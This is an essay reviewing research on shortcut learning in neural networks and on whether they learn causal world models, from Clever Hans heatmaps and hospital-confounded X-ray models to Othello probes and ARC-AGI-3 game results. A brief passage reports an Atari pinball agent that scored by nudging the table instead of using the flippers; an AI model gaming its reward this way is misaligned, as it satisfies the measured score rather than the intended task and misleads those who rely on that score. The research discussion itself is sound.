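Around 1900 a horse named Clever Hans became famous for doing arithmetic, until a psychologist found that it was reacting to small movements of the people who knew the answer. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar trick in a program that recognised horses. The paper compares a deep network with an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier, which summarises small patches of a picture and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, the two had almost the same average precision for horses, 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the older model.

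To see what each answer depended on, Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each model's output score among the pixels and drew the result as a heatmap. The network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider. The older model's heatmap highlighted the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag. The photographs came from the website Flickr, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that nobody had noticed the tags for years. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the older model no longer recognised a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it classified the car as a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the network.

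The network had its own fault in recognising aeroplanes. It needed square pictures, so the researchers had filled the empty strips around each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. In aeroplane photographs this usually produced plain blue bands of sky, and the network had learned to use these bands to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps by eye, and found it only when a program sorted the heatmaps into groups. They then confirmed that filling the strips differently strongly changed the network's output.

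They also examined a network that played Atari pinball better than people but never used the flippers. Instead, it kept the ball passing over a scoring switch by nudging the table gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting. On a real table this would probably end the game, but in the video game it earned a high score, which was all that training had rewarded.

### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

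Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Signs of pneumonia were recorded for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A deep network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

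The higher figure is misleading. The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. In the mixed set, many comparisons are between a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, and a model can get these right by recognising the hospital. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives an AUC of 0.861.

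Zech and colleagues trained a second network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) mistakenly attributes this near-perfect hospital recognition to the pneumonia network.

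Another experiment provides evidence that networks use a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
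| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they were trained on and, broadly, the worse they did on images from elsewhere. When the hospital did not predict the diagnosis, they did about equally well on both. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but this is the strongest of the four cases because the networks were ordinary, the data were real, and the researchers varied the suspected cause.

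### Why training prefers a shortcut

Suppose a network has to predict whether a bottle of milk has gone sour, and half of the bottles have. Warm storage causes the souring, and predicting from storage alone is right 90% of the time. In the shop that supplied the training data, one dairy delivered nearly all the bad milk and used blue caps, so predicting from cap color is right 98% of the time. In other shops, predicting from cap color is right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. If the two clues fail independently, 1,000 bottles divide as follows.

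| Which clue is right | Training shop | Other shops |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 882 | 450 |
| Only the cap | 98 | 50 |
| Only the storage | 18 | 450 |
| Neither | 2 | 50 |

The clues disagree on 116 bottles in the training shop, and the cap is right for 98 of them. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer, as it is for language models, training gives each clue a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right. The weight is ln(0.98/0.02) ≈ 3.89 for the cap and ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20 for storage. A network that uses both clues with these weights has an average loss of about 0.064, compared with 0.098 for one that uses only the cap and 0.325 for one that uses only storage.

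The trained network therefore uses both clues, but follows the cap whenever they conflict. It gets 980 bottles right in the training shop but only 500 elsewhere, where using storage alone would have got 900 right. When the clues conflict, it assigns a probability of 84% to the answer the cap indicates, although in other shops that answer is right only 10% of the time.

Testing on new bottles from the training shop would not reveal any of this, because the score would still be 98%. Collecting more training bottles there would not help either, since the proportions would stay the same. Including bottles from other shops would help if they made up more than a sixth of the training set, because the cap would then be right less than 90% of the time overall and storage would get the larger weight.

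Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that work on new examples from the same source as the training data but fail on examples from elsewhere. They trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to classify the pictures by position instead of shape. Once the positions changed, it did no better than guessing. The training pictures didn't indicate that shape was the intended clue. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the stars were bigger.

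Which rule a network learns in such a case depends on its inductive bias. A convolutional network could not have used position in this way, because its filters are the same everywhere in the picture. Geirhos and colleagues write that training tends to settle on whichever predictive feature is easiest to learn, and that even very large data sets contain plenty of shortcuts, because many shortcuts reflect real regularities in the world. Cows usually do stand on grass, for example, so a network that relies on the grass can fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

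### Patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has changed very slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The usual way to make one is to run gradient descent on the picture instead of the weights, nudging each pixel in the direction that makes the wrong answer more likely. Each change can be too small to see because the effects of many changes add up. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If a linear classifier gives each of them a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, changing every number by 0.01 in the right direction shifts the classifier's score by about 3.

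Many researchers regarded such errors as flukes of high-dimensional data or of a limited training set. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether the changes instead add patterns that really do predict the answer. They took photographs from CIFAR-10 and chose a new class at random for each, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog. They altered the picture slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks like dogs, ships and trucks with random labels.

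A new network trained only on this set classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, all pictures of a given class received the same wrong label, so anything a person could see in a picture consistently matched the wrong label. The network still classified 43.7% correctly. It could only have learned this from the invisible changes, so the same patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs and correlate with the correct classes there.

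Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples work like this, and they mention some that exploit no useful pattern. It is also unclear whether the patterns belong to cats and dogs or to something about how people take and store photographs, a question Buckner (2020) raises in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*. The training data cannot settle this question.

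Ilyas and colleagues conclude from this that, as long as networks rely on such patterns, an explanation of their answers cannot be both faithful and meaningful to people. For example, a heatmap edited to show only ears and whiskers would leave out part of what determined the answer.

### Shortcuts in the medical models of 2026

Modern models that take images and text were trained on far more data than these older classifiers, but they still use shortcuts. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on six collections of multiple-choice medical questions that come with images. On average, thirteen model set-ups answered 62.63% correctly with the full question, 53.96% without the image, and 29.71% with only the answer options.

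Shortcuts don't account for all of that 53.96%, since a patient's symptoms are legitimate evidence for a diagnosis. The effect of answer wording is harder to justify. In 306 questions, the right option was longer or more specific than the others. When Wang and colleagues edited the options to remove this difference, accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points, and the models chose the edited wrong options more often and the unedited ones less often. Wang and colleagues stress that the models may still use the images, but that a score on such questions cannot show how much.

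In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) ran a more precise test than removing the whole image. They used software to paint over only the evidence (the polyp, tumour or other lesion) in 219 images, then asked the models the same question as before, such as whether there was a polyp. As a control, they painted over a region of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone.

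Nine commercial models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, answered correctly for 82.9% to 88.8% of the original images with lesions. When the lesion was painted over, they still reported it in 41.1% to 61.6% of cases. They never reported one on a blank grey image, so they were not answering from the question alone. They also reported lesions in 9.0% to 30.9% of images from patients or sites without lesions, well below the rate for the erased images. Something else in the erased images seems to have prompted these answers, either the surrounding tissue or traces left by the painting.

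Leftover traces of the lesions cannot fully explain the models' predictions. Specialists examined 36 of the images with the lesion erased and judged that 20 showed no lesion, but the nine models still predicted one 43.3% of the time on those 20. With so few images, the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 56%.

Gurram and colleagues then trained a small model of their own on images edited in this way. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions while still getting 84.9% of the lesion images right. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, each with one image showing a polyp and one without from the same patient, it did no better than the original model. Adding unedited images to the training data improved its results on such pairs, including those from a hospital whose images were not in that data. A remedy for one shortcut can therefore work only on images like those used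 in training.

### Rats, students and people

These cases show that a high score does not guarantee good reasons, even when the test examples are new. Animals and people take shortcuts too, so the cases do not show that networks match patterns while people understand. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by distinguishing subtle shades of colour, which surprised the experimenters because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually using the smell of the paint. Similarly, a student who has memorised a chapter can do better in a multiple-choice exam than one who has tried to understand it. Guides to writing exams have warned for decades about right answers that are longer than the wrong ones.

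The philosopher Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics, including Lake and colleagues, compare networks with an idealised picture of people. He writes that human minds, judged by the same standard, are also black boxes with many of the same weaknesses. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats a shortcut as proof that a network is a fraud, but it doesn't answer the whole complaint from cognitive science. Buckner expressly leaves aside whether networks can distinguish causes from correlations.

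Lake and colleagues could also point out that a radiologist would never diagnose pneumonia from a metal token. But the radiologist already knows that the token isn't part of the patient, while the network had only images and labels. A person shown twenty photographs labelled A and B, without being told that the letters stood for animals, might well use snow to tell the groups apart. These cases support Lake and colleagues' point about the value of prior knowledge more than they support any claim about what networks cannot learn.

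The four cases also give limited support to the idea that the remedy is for a network to generate explanations of its outputs. Nobody found the faults through such explanations. The researchers found them by reading a simpler model, drawing heatmaps or testing at another hospital, and had planted the husky fault themselves. A truthful explanation such as "low risk, because the patient has asthma" would have alerted any doctor, but a false one such as "low risk, because the patient is young and breathing well" would have been worse than no explanation.

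A network that answers by a shortcut may also have learned the proper feature. The milk network gives storage a weight of 2.20, but the cap outweighs it. If someone set the cap's weight to zero, the network would be right about 90% of the bottles in every shop without more training. Its failures in other shops are good evidence about which clue decides its answers, but they don't show that it never learned the cause.

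## The reply that networks build models of the world too

Failures caused by shortcuts don't settle whether networks ever learn what produces their data. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the critique by Lake and colleagues in 2017 with 27 short commentaries. Many commentators liked the critique's list of ingredients but disagreed about where the ingredients come from and what form they take.

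### Models that nobody wrote down

Çağlar and Hanson (2017), in *Back to the future*, accuse the critics of confusing implicit with explicit knowledge. Knowledge is explicit if the learner can state it, for example as a rule, and implicit if it shows only in what the learner does. Çağlar and Hanson argue that neural networks do build implicit models, and that building them is inseparable from learning. They add that the demand for causal models and explained inferences is old in AI.

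Bruce MacLennan's commentary, *Benefits of embodiment*, makes a similar point about animals. They become physically competent by acting on their surroundings and socially competent by dealing with others. The neural models they acquire this way are implicit, and MacLennan argues that such models allow more fluent and nuanced behaviour than explicit ones. For example, most cyclists start a left turn by steering briefly to the right, though few know they do this.

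This is a good answer to the popular claim that a learner who cannot explain does not understand. It is weaker against Lake and colleagues, who credit infants with intuitive physics and so never required a learner to put its model into words. It also needs evidence that a network has an implicit model rather than an implicit shortcut. Without a way to tell the two apart, one could claim an implicit model for any network that predicts well, including the one that judged milk by the colour of the cap.

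### Learning the ingredients

In *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves*, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) accept nearly the whole list of ingredients. They agree that human-like intelligence depends on rich internal models and on prior knowledge of objects, minds and causes, but they want machines to learn these models with as little hand-design as possible.

They point out that physics and psychology are unusual because designers can copy from mature sciences. BPL, the program that learned characters from one example, worked because its designers had thought to describe characters as pen strokes. Nobody has a comparable theory of conversation, architecture, Japanese cooking or ice skating. The explanation-based programs of the 1980s had the same weakness, because someone had to supply their rules about cups.

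Botvinick and colleagues also answer the complaint that networks need too much training beforehand. They argue that BPL depended on "pretraining" too, because the people who gave it strokes drew on a lifetime of their own experience. A network by Rezende and colleagues could draw plausible new versions of a character after seeing one example. It needed extensive training first, but the same design also worked on photographs of faces, where strokes would be no use.

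Botvinick and colleagues also reject a blank slate and favour building very general knowledge into networks. Convolutional networks, for example, are built to treat every part of a picture alike. Another network, given only the assumption that the world consists of interacting objects, learned how physical systems move, and it still worked when the number of objects differed from those in its training.

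In their response, Lake and colleagues sorted the disagreements into three old debates: nature against nurture, coherent theories against fragments of theories, and symbols against the numbers spread across a neural network. They wanted to move beyond these debates. Since they had already declined to say where the ingredients come from, their dispute with DeepMind was mainly about which approach would work sooner.

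Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford argued in their commentary, *Theories or fragments?*, that human knowledge is too sparse and self-contradictory to form intuitive theories, and that people generalise flexibly from examples instead. If they are right, critics are holding networks to a standard that people don't meet.

### Fitting the world without its causes

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, defend networks on nearly opposite grounds from Çağlar and Hanson. They accept that networks do not explicitly model the causes behind their data, and argue that the brain mostly works the same way. Both have an enormous number of adjustable connections (human cortex has around 300 million per cubic millimetre), and both adjust them to fit a huge number of examples. Hasson and colleagues call this "direct fit" and compare it to evolution, which produces well-adapted animals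 without any understanding of why they are well adapted.

It works because of the difference between interpolation, which means filling in between known examples, and extrapolation, which means going beyond them. Suppose a learner predicts x² by storing the right answer at every tenth from 0 to 10 and joining neighbouring points with straight lines. Between 0 and 10 its error is never more than 0.0025, although it doesn't use the rule for squaring. If it continues its last line to x = 20, it predicts 299 instead of 400.

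If a network is trained on enough varied examples, hardly anything in daily life falls outside their range. Hasson and colleagues describe a face-recognition network trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people, which could also tell apart people it had never seen. They say that if it had been trained only on Western faces, it would do worse on East Asian ones, as people with similar experience do.

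This is a serious alternative to the view that people build models of the world, and it may well describe much of perception. But accepting it means accepting the critics' main point, that a learner of this kind has no protection when the world changes in a way its examples did not cover. Hasson and colleagues themselves say current models fall short on some high-level tasks.

McClelland (2022), in *Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks*, suggests that networks can capture intuition, but that what they lack, systematic thought of the kind used in logic and mathematics, is a cultural invention that people learn at school. Networks would therefore have to learn from proofs, diagrams and worked arguments, and practise pursuing explicit goals through intermediate steps. He judged that no artificial system could then match the achievements of a Newton or a Darwin,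 because human designers still had to identify the problem and organise the work.

### A test both sides could accept

For practical purposes, a learner has a causal model if it copes when the situation or the goal changes. Someone who understands the staircase light can predict what will happen if an electrician removes one of the switches, and can also leave the light off on purpose. Someone who has only memorised which switch positions go with light can leave it off, but can't predict the effect of removing a switch. High scores on new examples from the same source do not show that a learner has a causal model, because neither the situation nor the goal has changed. Being able to talk about the model does not show it either.

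Lake and colleagues should accept this test, since they proposed a version of it when they imagined Frostbite players who try to lose or to touch every ice floe once. Botvinick and colleagues should accept it too, because they write that a good model ought to work under a range of conditions, including some the learner has never met. But passing is a matter of degree, and a direct-fit learner will pass whenever its examples happen to cover the change, so a fair test has to use changes that the examples don't cover.

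### A board inside the network

The best-known evidence for learned models comes from the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip any opposing discs they trap. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, of the kind used for language, to predict legal next moves from lists of moves in 20 million random games. They never gave it the board or the rules.

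The network's top prediction was illegal only about once in 10,000 moves. To check whether it had memorised sequences, the researchers trained it again without the games that began with one opening move, which make up a quarter of all possible games. It still predicted legal moves in those games almost perfectly.

They then trained a second, small network, called a probe, to work out from the first network's internal values whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% when they applied the same method to an untrained network. The internal values therefore contained information about the board, but the network might not have been using it. To test this, Li and colleagues altered the values until the probe read one disc as having changed colour. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, with about 0.1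 wrong moves per position, compared with about 2.7 without the change. This worked even for boards that no legal game can reach.

The network therefore passes a version of the test, since it handled a situation that could not have occurred in training. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried another version in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, with a less favorable result. They examined how a trained network learns a new task from a few examples, reasoning that scientists use models of the world to draw conclusions from little data.

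In the Othello case, they gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a small sample, and checked its answers for other games. Lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different answers. Both measures are necessary because a network that always answered 0 would score perfectly on the first but zero on the second. Repeating this with many random labellings showed which games the network treated as alike. It tended to group boards by their legal next moves, even when the discs differed.

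The two findings are compatible. The network had information about the whole board and used it to work out the next move, but when it learned something new, it relied on the next moves rather than on the board. The second test also measures more than what the network knows, because further training changes the weights in whatever way reduces the loss fastest. The test still matters in practice, because Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on their measure also did better when trained on new tasks that depended on the same underlying state.

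### Planets without gravity

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. Johannes Kepler could also predict where planets would go, because he found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also covers falling apples and tides.

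Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A network that had found Newton's law would need only a few examples to learn this. Its predictions were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they found one that made no physical sense. They found a different formula when they used a different sample of solar systems. They conclude that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb for particular tasks.

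To support the claim that prediction by itself leads to deeper understanding, a network would have to find the underlying law, as Newton found the law of force that explains the planets' orbits. One could reply that Kepler did not find that law either, and that nobody thinks he was merely matching patterns, but this comparison shows at best that a network can do what Kepler did.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 narrow bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so at the start of training the network had no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, it had learned only roughly which bins were next to each other. Newton's law depends on the distance to the sun, which can't be computed without knowing how the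 bins are arranged.

Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This made small errors build up from step to step, which they cured by adding noise to the positions during training. The network now predicted well, but by fitting an ellipse to the whole path so far, like Kepler. To get Newton, they had to shorten its memory. For small time steps, Newton's laws give a planet's next position from the last two:

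> next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

One example is a planet in a circular orbit of radius 1, with a time step of 0.2 and units in which the sun's pull at that distance is 1. If the planet is at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier, its acceleration is (−1, 0) and the formula gives its next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network given only the most recent positions cannot fit a long curve, so it has to compute the acceleration. Liu and colleagues found that networks with a short memory represented the forces, while networks with a long memory represented the ellipse.

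Both sides of the argument can use this result. An ordinary network can learn Newton's law from orbits alone, and the knowledge that Liu and colleagues built in is of the very general kind that Botvinick and colleagues recommended, with nothing specific to gravity. But physicists who already knew the law chose what to build in, and a network trained on 20 billion tokens of orbits without that knowledge did not find the law.

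### Teaching a network to combine and explain

Lake himself later showed that an ordinary network could acquire one of his ingredients, compositionality. In 2023 he and Marco Baroni gave 25 people a small invented language in which, for example, "dax" meant a red circle and "fep" meant "three times", so "dax fep" meant three red circles. The participants had to work out the meanings from a few examples and then interpret new combinations. They gave the systematic answer about 81% of the time.

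Lake and Baroni then trained a standard network on a long series of such puzzles. The words changed meaning from one puzzle to the next, so the network had to learn to infer meanings from examples rather than memorise them. It gave the systematic answer about 82% of the time, and its mistakes resembled people's. Like them, it sometimes matched each word to exactly one circle. The network therefore learned to combine familiar parts without built-in symbols, though it needed training designed to encourage this. It still failed on outputs longer than those in training and on new kinds of sentence structure.

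Explanations can serve the same purpose. In 2022 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents (programs that act in an environment) to pick the odd one out of four objects in a virtual room. The odd object might be the only one with its colour, shape, texture or position. Whether an object is odd depends on the others, so a red object can be odd in one room and ordinary in the next. Agents that learned only from rewards did badly, but those that also had to predict a short explanation after each choice, such as why the object was or wasn't the odd one, learned the task.

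In another experiment, the right object differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture at once, so agents could find it by any one of them. Some agents also had to predict explanations that mentioned only one property, such as shape. When the researchers later separated the three properties, the agents given shape explanations mostly chose by shape. The explanations thus determined which of several equally successful clues the agents learned, which rewards alone could not do.

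Lampinen and colleagues also gave agents a wand that changed one property of an object, so they could find out by experiment which property determined the reward. The agents learned to use it only when they had explanations to predict. This is close to what the test requires, because the agents had to discover a cause by changing something. But the explanations came from a program that already had the right answers, so the agents had a teacher and were not explaining things to themselves. Still, the effect resembles the one in Williams and Lombrozo's robot experiments, where people who had to explain were less likely to settle for the easy feature.

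Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that good outputs imply good models. They studied small networks that draw a picture by computing each pixel's colour from its position. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks with gradient descent to draw the same pictures, and these networks reproduced them almost perfectly.

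The bred and trained networks produced the same picture of a skull, so a test score could not have distinguished them. But changing a single weight in the bred network could open the mouth or make one eye wink while the rest stayed in proportion, whereas changing a weight in the trained network usually distorted the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" and "entangled" because it spreads one idea over unconnected parts and mixes separate ideas together. They compared networks for only a handful of pictures, and the idea that large language models have the same defect is a hypothesis.

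### The three old cases

The critics' figures on Atari games are out of date. Botvinick and colleagues noted in 2017 that new techniques had sharply reduced the practice that programs needed. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, which learned each of 26 games from about two hours of play and had a median score slightly above the human tester's. EfficientZero learns to predict the results of its moves and uses those predictions to plan ahead. In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues reached a similar level with a program that does not plan ahead, so matching human scores after a similar amount of practice does not show that a program has a causal model. On Frostbite, both programs remained well below the human tester, who had needed far more practice than the two researchers who watched the YouTube video.

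On the handwritten character test, a network by Pranav Shyam and colleagues had an error rate of about 1.5% by 2017, lower than people's 4.5%, though it had more training data than BPL. When Lake and two colleagues reviewed progress in 2019, they found that most researchers had switched to easier versions of this test. They also found much less progress on the other tasks they had set, such as dividing a character into strokes and inventing new ones. They wanted a single model that could do all of these tasks, as a person can, so its knowledge would again have to remain usable when the goal changed.

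The captions that missed a plane crash would be poor evidence about today's models. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it showed the model a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a moving taxi and asked what was unusual about it. The model said what the man was doing and where. But this one selected success is no stronger as evidence than the three selected failures. In a more systematic study published in 2025, Luca Schulze Buschoff and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on block towers, causal judgements and other people's preferences, which correspond to three of the ingredients. The best models described the pictures well but did worse than people on all three. Those models are now several generations old, but more recent ones still have trouble describing only what an image shows. The nine commercial models tested in 2026 continued to report lesions that researchers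 had erased.

### Unfamiliar games in 2026

The closest thing to a current Frostbite test is a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests that are easy for people and hard for machines. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how players enter simple turn-based games without instructions and have to explore, find the goal, work out the rules and plan. The games use no language or outside knowledge beyond basic notions such as objects, so a player cannot recall the answer from memory.

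ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public who each spent 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game and earned five dollars for every game they beat. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the 135 games, meaning that at least two people beat each one. But on the 25 games whose results are public, people succeeded in only 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who tried one of these games beat it, while only two of fourteen beat another.

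The score rewards players for learning with few moves. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among first-time human players who completed it, and ARC Prize counts only actions in the game, not time spent thinking. The formula is

> level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the baseline is 10 actions, a program that needs 10 actions scores 1, one that needs 20 actions scores 0.25, and one that needs 100 actions scores 0.01. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first, so a program that completes only the first four can get at most 10/15 of the points, about 67%.

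When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1%. That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* named one typical failure "True Local Effect, False World Model". A model would correctly notice what a move did but build a wrong account of the game. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the record was 30.2% in late July. By December, models had reached the human baseline.

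| Model | Date | Score with the standard software, % | Best reported score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3 | 100 |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For the later models, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores with the standard software, and ARC Prize lists the higher scores.

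The two columns differ because they use different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model remembers. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chose to write. The other kind, which ARC Prize calls a "Provider Adapter", uses the model company's own software to preserve the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condense it when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when the harness preserved its reasoning. Eight of the eleven people who tried that game had beaten it.

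Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that the widely quoted jump from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra compares results from different harnesses. The like-for-like figure for Astra was 62.7%. The correction is fair, but the headline overstates it. The weights were the same in both Astra runs, and the adapter preserved the model's own earlier reasoning. A person who forgot everything between moves except a few notes would also do worse. The higher scores are probably more relevant for comparing the model with people, while the standard harness is better for comparing models with one another.

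Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, but how it played matters more to the dispute about models. ARC Prize reports that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of the game and planning moves. These are explicit models in the sense of Çağlar and Hanson. They are also fairly close to what Lake and colleagues had in mind, and Astra wrote them without being given a theory of the game.

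Smaller systems can do this too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that run on a single graphics card, using a model whose weights anyone can download. Each agent makes a few moves to test a guess about a game's rules, then records in its files which rules it has confirmed and which guesses it has ruled out. Nobody trains the model on the test games. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

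ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are far simpler than the world outside, because they always respond to a move in the same way and have fixed goals. They also do not test whether a player can pursue a new goal in a game it has already learned, which was the other half of Lake and colleagues' challenge. Still, a program that enters an unknown game, learns by experiment how it works and then wins in fewer moves than most people has coped with a changed situation. Calling this mere pattern matching would stretch the phrase so far that it also covered what the people in San Francisco did.

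McClelland's examples of what networks could not do also went out of date quickly. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team put the benchmark results in the same class as two mathematical proofs from 2026, OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes equations and one of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Mathematicians had posed both problems long before, so McClelland's point about recognising which problem to work on is less clearly out of date than his point about solving problems.

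### Experience and resemblance to people

Another part of the critique is that networks need far more experience than people, and the evidence for this depends on whether earlier training counts. The best models now need no more moves than a person to learn a new game, but they have already had an enormous amount of training. A child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words by the age of about thirteen, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on some 15 trillion tokens, about 150,000 times as many. The face network in Hasson and colleagues' example was trained on images of 8 million people, whereas a typical person knows about 5,000 faces.

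Defenders can answer, as they did in 2017, that evolution gave people a long training of their own. That may be true, but it doesn't explain the difference, because a genome is far too small to hold anything like 15 trillion words of experience. Whatever evolution passed on must be very compact, and nobody yet knows how to give a network an equally compact start.

An experiment without neural networks shows how much a few well-chosen assumptions can do. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) built a program that searches for the shortest rule explaining a puzzle. With some built-in knowledge of shapes and objects and almost no training data, it solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the game benchmark, for a few thousandths of a cent each. The program is far less capable than GPT-6.2,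 which scores 95.8% on a different set of puzzles from the same benchmark.

A machine can also do a task as well as people without doing it the way they do. Kriegeskorte and Mok (2017), in *Building machines that adapt and compute like brains*, predicted that this difference would get more attention as machines mastered more tasks. They argue that a model of human thinking should make the same errors as people, be slow on the same items, and match the brain's internal processing. They apply the same standard to the critics' side, noting that BPL needs a realistic amount of data but an unrealistic amount of computation.

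By this standard, Lake and Baroni's network is one of the better candidates, since it reproduced people's mistakes as well as their successes. The game-playing models of 2026 are poor candidates. People fail at most of their attempts at the public games, while these models almost never fail, so the models are clearly doing something different or doing the same thing much better. *How Can Deep Neural Networks Inform Theory in Psychological Science?* argues that researchers can still describe the mechanisms inside networks in the functional terms that psychologists use for people. If so, a network could share some of the mind's methods without sharing its limits, but researchers would have to examine the mechanisms of both to find out which methods they share.

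## How well people can say why

The simplest way to find out how people reach their answers is to ask them. Psychologists have been testing how well this works for half a century, and people are worse at explaining their answers than most would expect. Yet people who complain that neural networks cannot explain their answers usually take for granted that humans can explain theirs.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

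Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a supposed consumer survey in which they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer suggested it. Anyone who preferred a pair for its knit or sheerness was describing a difference that did not exist.

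In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered quick questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, learning a pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason, and said things like "My mother uses Tide" instead. But about half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it without learning the pair, so "My mother uses Tide" may have been the whole truth for them, though group averages cannot show which students they were.

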